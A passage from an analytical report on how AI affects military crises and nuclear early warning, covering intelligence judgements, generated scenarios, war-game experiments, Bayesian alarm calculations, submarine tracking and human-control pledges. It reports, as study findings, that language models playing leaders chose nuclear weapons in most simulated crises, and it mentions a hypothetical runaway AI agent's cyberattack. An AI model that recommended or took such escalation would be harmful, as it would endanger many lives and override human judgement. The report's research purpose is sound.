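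The exercise included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, and by then the public might already be demanding a tougher response. A government that delays can also lose the initiative. But Chivvis and Kavanagh see a benefit if officials use the extra time to consider other options.

Carnegie had invited the experts at the workshop to think about AI, so it's not surprising that they questioned the assistant. A minister who has read the same system's summaries every morning for two years might not question it. The workshop also had no comparison group working without an assistant.

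### What an opponent intends

Satellite images can show tanks moving towards a border but not what orders their commanders have received. *59 Percent Likely Hostile* described this problem of judging intent in the case of three men a kilometre away. A government's intent is even harder to judge because its leader may not have decided what to do yet.

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, studied whether AI could forecast wars, coups and similar events. They found no system that could do so reliably. Such events are rare, and data on past ones are patchy and inconsistent. Leaders may also act on impulse or conceal their plans, and one unknown person can start a chain of events, as when a fruit seller's self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The researchers saw more promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk and work out possible consequences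 just after a shock, particularly in countries that intelligence services usually neglect.

Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two reported successes. The company Rhombus Power is said to have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. These successes are weak evidence of reliability without the number of false alarms, because a system that predicts attacks often enough will sometimes be right. The Taliban attacked often enough for engineers to compare many forecasts with what happened, but large invasions are rare. Models have improved a good deal since the study appeared in April 2025, but there are still few invasions to test them on. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected better data to solve many of the problems that further AI research would not.

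Context can change the meaning of an accurate observation. In June 2025, after American strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. It had given advance notice, nobody was killed, and the exchange soon ended. A program with access only to radar tracks would have correctly reported ballistic missiles heading for an American base. If it had also received the diplomatic messages, it might have identified the advance notice as a sign of restraint. The danger is greatest when leaders accept a conclusion about intent from software that has data only on military movements.

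An overconfident assessment can also understate a threat. If software has correctly labelled a neighbour's last nine troop movements as exercises, the government may leave its border thinly defended during the tenth. Accurate forecasts of intent would reduce both dangers, but leaders need to know how often a system has raised false alarms and missed attacks before they can rely on it.

### Too many plausible futures

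Theories of crisis usually assume that leaders know too little about each other. A newer argument is that generative AI could instead give them too many possibilities to consider. A language model can write 500 accounts of how a dispute over a strait might develop, with dates, speeches and ship names, faster than a planning staff can write one, but these accounts add no information about what the opponent is doing.

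The accounts could still influence a crisis. If 200 of the 500 end in missile strikes, planners may start to treat that outcome as normal and prepare for it. When the opponent then moves a few ships, officials who have read many accounts that begin this way take the movement as the start of an attack. They disperse their aircraft, and the opponent notices and puts its own forces on alert, which seems to confirm that an attack is coming.

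The 200 out of 500 measures how often this model, given this request, writes an ending with missile strikes, and is not a 40% chance that strikes will happen. The model may write that ending too often because historians and strategists have published far more about crises that escalated than about those that subsided. Another 5,000 runs would measure the frequency more precisely but would reveal nothing new about the opponent.

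Parts of the argument are less convincing. Too much information is an old problem. Roberta Wohlstetter concluded in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that American analysts had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack but could not pick them out from everything else. Planners have also written imaginary futures for decades, more to prepare for surprises than to predict them. A model could just as easily list innocent explanations that frightened officials had overlooked, and the evidence to expect if each were true. No experiment appears to have measured whether generated scenarios make officials more willing to use force.

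Leaders also make these decisions in groups, where people may hide their doubts to preserve agreement. Psychologists call this groupthink, and it is a recurring concern in research on AI and the decision to go to war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of this research. Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could weaken groupthink by challenging a favoured plan, or strengthen it if nobody dares contradict the AI. One of their experts compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

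Officials who read the same AI summary can become overconfident in its conclusion even if none of them is in awe of the machine. Suppose the defence minister, the foreign minister and the intelligence chief all read the same summary before a meeting, and each concludes that an attack is likely. Each then hears two experienced colleagues agree and becomes more certain, although all three opinions come from that summary. If they had written down their views before reading it, the meeting would have started with three separate judgements.

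Governments can also appoint someone to argue against the recommendation. That person needs the original reports and enough standing to be heard. Teaching officials about AI's weaknesses may help, but a junior analyst who understands them still has to contradict superiors. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the department with the most money will probably build the best system. In Washington that is likely to be the Pentagon, so the advice could favour military options even if nobody intends it to.

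### What officials do when a machine did the analysis

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action in a crisis when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Similarly, the Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* approved fewer strikes when the information came from a machine, although they were choosing targets in a war, while the American experts were considering whether to use force against another state.

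This caution lowers the risk of war if the machine's report is false, but may raise it if the report is true and a quick show of force would have deterred the attacker. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI analysis makes crises safer. The caution also depends on officials knowing where the analysis came from, because a president who isn't told that software helped produce an assessment has no reason to be more careful than usual.

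The experiment's date also matters because it appeared in October 2022, just before chatbots made generative AI familiar to the public. Horowitz's later article suggests that people often overrate a technology when it is new and underrate it once it has improved. The experts' caution doesn't fit that early overrating very well, though reluctance to use force isn't a direct measure of trust.

More recent work by the researcher Whyte used two large simulations to compare how military and policy professionals handled a crisis with no AI, with AI as an aid, and with AI that could make decisions itself. According to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), participants hesitated when AI was in charge, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without it. Armies mostly use the software as an aid, so current practice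 most resembles the condition in which the professionals were least wary.

### Language models in the leader's chair

In another kind of experiment, language models play the leaders. The best-known recent example is from King's College London. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models in the King's simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, and that the New York Post described them as more willing than people to start a nuclear war. The commentary accepts the headline as accurate but argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

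Games in which a model plays a leader are weak evidence of how human leaders would act on a model's advice. The model has no cabinet to persuade and no family at risk in the capital, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. A president can also ignore a model's advice. If a model recommended a nuclear strike in 95 crises out of 100 and the president refused every time, the recommendations might have no effect, or they might make an air strike seem moderate to a president who would otherwise have chosen sanctions. A game between models would not show which of these happens, but an experiment that gave officials the same crisis with and without the advice could.

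War games with human players have other weaknesses. According to an article in War on the Rocks, researchers usually run only a few games and can't control many of the variables, and the games push players towards action more than real crises do. Models solve the first problem because they can play a thousand games overnight. But running one model a thousand times is more like studying one strange player than surveying a thousand leaders. These games are more useful for testing the model as a product. A defence ministry could give a model fifty crises in which the right answer was to wait, and reject it if it kept recommending force.

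### Whether the other side meant it

In their other experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg described an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved.

Retaliating after a malfunction may be reasonable, even though a malfunction is no sign of hostility. A government that deploys a weapon it knows may fail is knowingly putting other countries' soldiers at risk, and retaliation might discourage it from doing so again. The experiment concerned weapons, so it doesn't show how officials would respond if an enemy officer had fired after software mislabelled a ship. They might blame the officer as they would for any human error, or excuse him because the software was wrong.

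The organisers told Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts that intelligence indicated China had taken people out of part of its decision-making. A government might do this openly to make a threat believable, since nobody could then persuade it to back down. The experts could not tell whether a person or a machine was behind each Chinese move, so they did not know what the moves meant. People already tend to see other governments as more coordinated than they are, and Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials who overrate AI to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act.

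The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade suggests how hard it is to convince another state that an attack was a mistake. The United States said it had used a wrong map. Many Chinese people did not believe that such an advanced military could make such a simple mistake, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. A military known for excellent AI might have more trouble persuading others that its software had misidentified an embassy as a depot.

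A government could also sink a patrol boat deliberately to test an opponent's nerve, then blame a faulty algorithm. If the opponent pretends to believe this, both sides can step back, but the pretence may also invite another test. An admission of error is easier to believe when the government accepts some loss, for instance by withdrawing the system, paying compensation or letting the other side's experts see the records. Doubt about intent is most dangerous when neither side can offer such proof before the other has to respond.

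### When a clearer picture calms a crisis

Governments sometimes prepare for war because they wrongly believe that a neighbour is doing so. Software that searches every new satellite image could show that the neighbour's tanks are still in their sheds and its soldiers still on leave, which would give a worried government a reason to wait. Balakrishnan and colleagues also hope that earlier warning will give leaders more time to prepare when the threat is real.

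Accurate intelligence can reassure a government only if its fear of attack is mistaken. The United States had a good picture of the Russian forces around Ukraine in early 2022 and publicly warned of an invasion, but Russia invaded anyway. Accurate intelligence can also tempt a government that wants war by showing it when to attack, for example when a rival has sent its best brigades to the other end of the country for a month. It is more likely to calm a crisis when both sides have it and neither wants to fight.

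CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how they judge the risk of escalation, and that blinding a rival's systems is more dangerous. An army that intends to attack has good reason to jam sensors and break into networks first, so a government that suddenly loses its machine-generated intelligence may assume that an attack has begun, even if the cause is a software fault. The more it depends on the software, the fewer other sources of information it will have. Human observers with radios and an agreement not to interfere with each other's warning systems would both reduce this risk.

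### One report, two border crises

Suppose two states share a river border. The smaller state's software reports that three of its neighbour's brigades are moving towards the river and labels the movement "preparing to attack". The neighbour is in fact holding an exercise.

Assume that 5% of movements on this scale precede an attack, and that the software gives this label to 90% of real preparations and 15% of exercises. The chance of an attack, given the label, is then:

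(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.24

In the version without a check, ministers see the label at nine o'clock but not the 24%. They call up the reserves at noon. By evening the neighbour's own software has labelled the call-up "preparing to attack", and its generals, who had brought only blank ammunition for the exercise, send for live shells. Next morning the smaller state's software detects the ammunition trains. Ministers take this as confirmation of the first report, although their own call-up prompted the neighbour to send for the ammunition. Each government now has accurate evidence that the other is getting ready to fight, and each fears that the other will attack first.

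In the other version, ministers receive the same report at nine. They put existing border troops on alert, leave the reserves at home and send an observer to the neighbour's railheads. The observer hasn't seen the software's label or its images, and he looks for field hospitals, live ammunition and blood supplies, which exercises seldom need. Suppose he would find them before 80% of real attacks and during 10% of exercises. By seven in the evening he has found none, and the chance of an attack falls from 24% to about 7%. The ministers keep watching but don't call up the reserves. If he had found them, the chance would have risen to about 72%.

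Applying both policies to 1,000 such movements shows that the check has a drawback. In the right-hand column, the government mobilises only if the observer confirms the label.

| | Machine report alone | With an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilises before a real attack (out of 50) | 45 | 36 |
| Fails to mobilise before a real attack | 5 | 14 |
| Mobilises against an exercise (out of 950) | about 143 | about 14 |

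The observer prevents about 128 needless mobilisations but leaves the country unready for nine more attacks. Whether that means fewer wars depends on how often a needless mobilisation starts a war and how often a timely mobilisation deters an attacker. If mobilising would have deterred half of the attackers, the check prevents more wars than it allows when more than about 3.5% of needless mobilisations lead to war. This comparison counts only the number of wars, and an army caught by surprise may also lose more people.

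The check took ten hours. A government with 42 hours to decide has time for that, but one with six hours does not, unless the observer is already at the railhead when the report arrives. The observer also has to be independent. If his headquarters had told him to confirm an attack, or if the neighbour had hidden its ammunition from him, his report would be much weaker evidence.

A government also has to act on what the observer finds. In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus to check and found no evidence of a buildup. Egypt, which had other reasons to show strength, kept moving its army into Sinai, and war began three weeks later.

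### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The smaller state's ministers could also have telephoned their neighbour. The United States and China announced a line for a similar purpose on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. The White House said the two countries had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese version said "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The countries also created a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

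Neither announcement defines an incident. A cyberattack by a runaway AI agent would presumably count, and so might a drone that strayed across a line at sea. It is less clear whether an officer would have to report that he had fired on a ship because software mislabelled it. The channel could help most with doubt about intent in that kind of case. If one side sent a message within minutes that a drone had malfunctioned and was returning to base, the other could check on its own radar that the drone had turned round.

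Horowitz proposes a more detailed arrangement, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Officers who had already discussed a type of drone would find it easier to interpret a message that one had malfunctioned.

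A channel between governments works only if the other side answers. After the embassy bombing, China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A government also can't report an error it hasn't noticed. The headquarters that struck the school in Minab did not know it had relied on a wrong record, so officials calling in the first hour would have repeated the mistake.

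In November, officials still described the channel as unfinished. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* listed the line among the aims of the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. The Chinese account of that meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

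The next day Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in the talks' written statements. Even if both governments keep to it, it would not prevent the first version of the border crisis, in which ministers made every decision themselves. Liao told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and working through some together would be a practical task for the new dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to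 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

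## Nuclear warning and hidden nuclear forces

The ministers in the river crisis could wait ten hours for an observer's report. A nuclear missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine offshore may take less than 15 minutes. Nuclear powers therefore try to detect an attack before anything explodes, and they try to hide some of their weapons from enemies. Software can help judge whether missiles are on their way, but a false warning could start a war. Software can also help find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. A government that fears losing its hidden weapons may be unwilling to wait in a crisis, even if all its information is correct.

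### Satellites and radars

Early-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. They can report a launch within about a minute, but they lose track of the missile when its engines burn out a few minutes later. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so radars on the ground can't detect a distant missile until it has climbed above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes after the satellite report. The radars can then track its path and estimate where it will land.

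Crews compare satellite and radar data because the two systems produce different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to a satellite but gives no radar echo. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack. A heat sensor pointed at Soviet launch sites would not have produced that false alarm.

The comparison fails if something corrupts the data after they leave the sensors. In November 1979 a training tape got into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the tape as real, because a realistic exercise reproduces every signal of an actual attack. He is right if the AI receives only the feed that the tape has replaced. Officers in 1979 contacted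 the warning sites directly and learned that the sites were detecting nothing unusual. Software with a separate connection to each site could also have found that the display didn't match the sites' readings.

Accurate tracking doesn't reveal what a rocket is for. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

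### What Petrov's decision can prove

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) states that the alert carried the system's highest confidence rating and that Petrov was supposed to report it up the chain of command immediately. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction instead of an attack, though some accounts say that he did not report the alarm.

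Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, mentions two: five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, and the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that radar operators had also seen nothing, but that he had never been certain the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

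The evidence falls well short of supporting Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that retaliation was "almost certain" if Petrov had passed on the alarm. He had no power to launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the country's leaders, and the radars would still have shown nothing. But the danger was real. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. Nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done with only a few minutes to decide.

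The case shows that a warning system can be wrong at its highest confidence and that a person who knows its weaknesses can catch the error, but it doesn't show how often people will. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under pressure. Petrov thought that another officer on duty that night might have raised the alarm. His rule about five missiles could also have failed, since an enemy might open a real attack with a few missiles aimed at leaders and their communications. Most of what is public about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right.

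Nazir and Imtiaz contrast Petrov, who understood that Oko could fail, with an official who receives a "94%" chance of attack from a neural network whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official has a harder job, but Petrov didn't need to know that sunlight had caused the error. He knew that the system was new and that other evidence didn't fit. A future officer could know the same about a neural network if someone keeps the radar results separate and tells her how well engineers have tested the software.

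### The same alarm in peace and in a crisis

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, Bayes' rule, which gave the value of a flag on a launcher, gives the chance afterwards:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × p) / (0.99 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

The alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, whatever they were before. The table also shows the effect of a radar that is as accurate as the satellites and whose errors are independent of theirs.

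| Chance of attack beforehand | After a satellite alarm | If the radar then sees nothing | If the radar also gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |

A satellite alarm is probably false on a quiet day, when leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, but the same alarm is probably true in a crisis, when they put it at 1 in 100. Even if radar then detects nothing, the chance of an attack in the crisis is still 9%, the same as on the quiet day after the satellite alarm but before the radar check.

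A government has good reason to worry more if an attack has become more likely, but not if its fear comes from a rumour. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media. If a recording like that, worthless as evidence, led a government to raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the government would judge the next alarm 91% likely to be true when the right figure was still 9%. It would make this error even though the warning system had worked as designed.

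A 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear attack is also higher than it sounds, because if each check covers one day, it amounts to about 3.6% a year. A government that thought the risk was 1 in 1,000 a year should treat an alarm as less than 0.3% likely to be true. With daily checks, the system would still give a false alarm about once every three years.

The false alarm rate may rise in a crisis too. Armies move missiles, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors, so warning software has to classify patterns that were rare in peacetime. If false alarms rose to one in 100 checks, an alarm during the crisis would have about a 50% chance of being correct, instead of 91%. Leaders who relied on the peacetime error rate would be overconfident in the alarm.

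### Whether AI would improve warning

The main argument for AI in early warning is that it would give leaders more time. Messmer thinks software could recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more of the data, leaving leaders longer to decide and to calm the crisis. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) also argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection, if governments implement it properly.

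How much time software could save depends on what causes the delay now. It can't make a missile climb above a radar's horizon any sooner, but it may compare the data faster. If officers need four minutes for that comparison and software needs one, leaders gain three minutes, which is a tenth of a 30-minute flight or a fifth of a 15-minute one. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time, so faster analysis would help them more, but they would also have less chance of correcting its mistakes.

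Testing is the biggest difficulty. Engineers can measure false alarms by running the software every day in peacetime, but nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks to train or test it on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that they would have to use simulations. A figure such as "detects 99% of attacks" would therefore describe simulated attacks, and a real enemy might do something the designers hadn't imagined. An adversary could also hack the software or feed it false signals. If a government trusted the software enough to cut the number of officers on watch, there might be nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

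Refusing to use good software also has risks. Horowitz argues that officials who distrust an algorithm too much could miss its evidence that a warning is false. If software in 1983 had recognised sunlight on clouds, nobody would have needed to rely on Petrov. Recognising known causes of false alarms is the best use for software in a warning centre, because engineers have plenty of real data on sunlight, clouds and research rockets to train it on. The software could then alert officers when an alarm resembles a known mistake, while they continued to receive separate satellite and radar reports.

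How leaders respond to an alarm depends on their forces. Some countries can launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the enemy's arrive. Land-based missiles in fixed silos create pressure to do this, because an enemy knows where they are and could destroy them. Lin observes that getting rid of such missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, whether or not the warning system used AI, but he takes no position on whether countries should get rid of them.

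In 2025 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published a study of military AI and nuclear escalation by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They say Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers. A false alarm that might prompt Russia to launch could leave India with hours to find the error. However, the Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launching on warning.

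Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which the system would slow down and require more checks when it received unusual data. A country with submarines safely at sea could adopt this with little risk, because the submarines could still retaliate after an attack. A country that relied on silos might have to choose between launching before radar confirmed the attack and risking its missiles by waiting.

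It is unclear how far this has gone. Nazir and Imtiaz write that AI has already entered the nuclear domain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general with some inside experience of these systems, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. But he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. The two claims are consistent only if the AI helps prepare decisions without being part of the formal procedure.

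### Searching for submarines and launchers

A second-strike force deters an attack because the attacker expects some of the force to survive. Submarines hide underwater, and mobile launchers drive between hiding places on land. If an enemy could find and destroy them all at once, it might hope to strike without nuclear retaliation.

Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an enemy has the same chance of locating each one at a given moment. If a success or failure with one boat doesn't affect the others, the chance of finding all four is:

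P(all four) = P(one)⁴

If the enemy has a 50% chance of finding each boat, it has only a 6% chance of finding them all. If the chance for each boat rises to 90%, the chance of finding them all rises to 66%. A moderate improvement in the search can therefore make a large difference to the threat. Even at 90%, at least one submarine escapes about a third of the time, and a single boat may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of targets. The enemy would also have to sink the boats it found before any could fire.

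Countries with small nuclear forces are in a weaker position. Britain always keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. If only one is out, a 90% chance of finding it is a 90% chance of finding the whole force at sea.

AI could help militaries search for hidden nuclear forces. Drones could watch the roads that mobile launchers use, and software could combine their video with satellite images and radio signals. At sea, navies could place sensors in narrow passages such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and software could pick out a submarine's sound from other noise. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval programme that set out to gather ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

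Mobile launchers are hard to track and hit because they can move while a missile is in flight. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be 20 km away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. It could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would rule out much of that area. An attacker would have to watch every launcher continuously and at the same time, and redirect each missile in flight. Losing sight of two or three launchers in a tunnel could ruin the attack.

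Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so searchers depend mainly on sound. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay out for a long time on limited battery power, and it can't easily send its findings home. A sensor at a narrow passage can detect a submarine going through, but not where it goes next. A day later, a submarine travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in a half-circle of open sea about the size of Portugal. The sensors will also pick up whales, storms and fishing boats, so most alerts may be false, as they were for the detector in the wood.

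The side hiding its nuclear forces can respond. Crews can put launchers in tunnels, use dummy vehicles, turn off their radios and move when no satellite is overhead. Navies can make submarines quieter, send out decoys that imitate their sound, or keep them in waters that their own ships protect. Machine learning could help them too, for instance by finding the routes and hours that an enemy's satellites cover least. These measures cost money, and a submarine that stays silent is harder for its own government to reach.

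SIPRI concludes that the most important second-strike forces of technologically advanced states will probably remain survivable in the near term. It is less confident about smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Horowitz also doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent, but warns that this could change if batteries, communications and algorithms improve faster than experts expect. Neither study reports a field test of tracking an entire submarine fleet or missile force. Navies would keep the results of such a test secret, so the public evidence is mostly reasoning from physics.

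SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This shows that a nuclear power can lose some nuclear-capable weapons without using nuclear weapons in response, at least while its submarines and land-based missiles remain. The attacks provide little evidence about the safety of a hidden force, because bombers on an airfield are much easier to find than submarines.

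### Why belief can be enough

A government has no reliable way to measure an enemy's tracking software. It sees budgets, exercises, boasts by officials and perhaps a stolen document. If it concludes that the enemy has a 90% chance of finding each of its submarines when the real figure is 50%, it will act on the 90%. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) lists likely responses, including holding weapons at higher alert and preparing to strike before the enemy can destroy them. The government might also build more missiles. SIPRI thinks concern about American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

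The attacker's beliefs matter too. If a government thought it could find all four submarines but had only a 50% chance of finding each, it might attack and discover that two had survived. Sethi thinks such overconfidence could lead to a huge miscalculation. But she also thinks that no government can be certain of destroying everything, and that uncertainty about retaliation should discourage an attack however good the software becomes.

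Her argument is more convincing for the attacker than for the country under threat. A sensible attacker with a 66% chance of finding all four submarines would not strike, because it would still face a one-in-three risk of nuclear retaliation. But the threatened government sees a two-in-three chance of losing its submarines in an attack, so it may put its forces on alert even though its enemy has no plan to strike.

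A government that trusts its submarines to stay hidden can wait for radar confirmation after a satellite alarm, because it could still retaliate after an attack. One that thinks its submarines are exposed has more reason to launch its other missiles at once. It may also be more inclined to expect an attack, which makes the same alarm look more credible. One country's submarine-search program can therefore make a false alarm in another country's warning centre more dangerous, even though the two systems are not connected.

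### Caution, temptation and conventional weapons

Horowitz argues for caution because a government confident that its second-strike forces could retaliate gains little by saving a few seconds with an unreliable algorithm. Automation may be more tempting to a government that fears losing its whole force, and he suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan could fall into this group. Authoritarian leaders may also be tempted because software won't disobey an order to launch.

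Horowitz also applies his pattern of early overconfidence and later distrust to nuclear systems. He considers the period of overconfidence the most dangerous and thinks a little excess distrust of systems that detect missiles may be useful. His model is conceptual, and he gives no data on nuclear forces.

Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons partly to its conventional weakness compared with the United States. That is plausible, but it means that arsenal size alone doesn't predict how cautious a state will be. Some of Perimeter's defenders have argued that it made leaders more patient, since they no longer had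 to launch at the first alarm to be sure of retaliating.

The danger that SIPRI describes would remain even if states were cautious about using AI in nuclear systems. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either kind. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite to help win a conventional battle might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the victim also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, the attack could raise the risk of nuclear war even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command.

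Lin concludes that governments should judge each use separately. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky, and considers a proposal more sensible the more of them it meets. These conditions give very different results when applied to three possible uses.

| Lin's condition | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Judging a missile warning | Predicting an enemy's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
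| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Similar commercial uses exist | Yes | Partly | Few |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Sometimes |
| Someone can check the answer | Yes, by inspecting the part | For false alarms, but hardly for attacks | Rarely |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if crews keep the separate readings | Yes |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Only before a launch | Only before leaders act on it |

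AI could also strengthen human control in modest ways. Lin suggests using it to alert supervisors to signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or to recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. People would have time to review these alerts.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, supports a use that does badly in the table. He opposes giving AI any authority to launch, but wants American planners to use it to estimate how an adversary would respond to a strike. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model then estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among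 several.

Planners already have to guess at such reactions, and a model might help them consider one they had overlooked. Peters argues that not using models would be irresponsible if they predict better than people. But nobody can show that they do, because there are too few similar crises to check the 10% against. A commander who sees 10% for one option and 6% for another may choose the second because of a meaningless difference. The model would be safer if it gave reasons and possible responses without percentages.

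### What the pledges cover

Public debate has concentrated on keeping the launch decision with humans. SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised this. The promise is easy to make because, as Lin notes, no serious proposal would give a computer the decision. The states' wording differs on what else people must control.

| Statement | Who made it | What people must control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
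|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Partly, but it doesn't define "informing" |
| Defence AI strategy, 2022 | United Kingdom | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | No |
| Paper for a nuclear treaty conference, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Partly, but it doesn't mention AI |
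| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as an American official described it | United States and China | The launch of any "major military operation" | No |

The word "informing" makes two of these pledges broader than the rest, but neither specifies what a person must do with the information. Suppose a colonel in a warning centre reads "attack under way, 97%" on a screen that merges data from every satellite and radar. She telephones the president, who orders a launch. Every government in the table could claim to have kept its word, because people informed the president and made the decision, even though the colonel and the president saw only the software's conclusion. Lin gives a similar example, and says it is unclear whether the "loop" in the American pledge includes the assessment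 of early-warning data.

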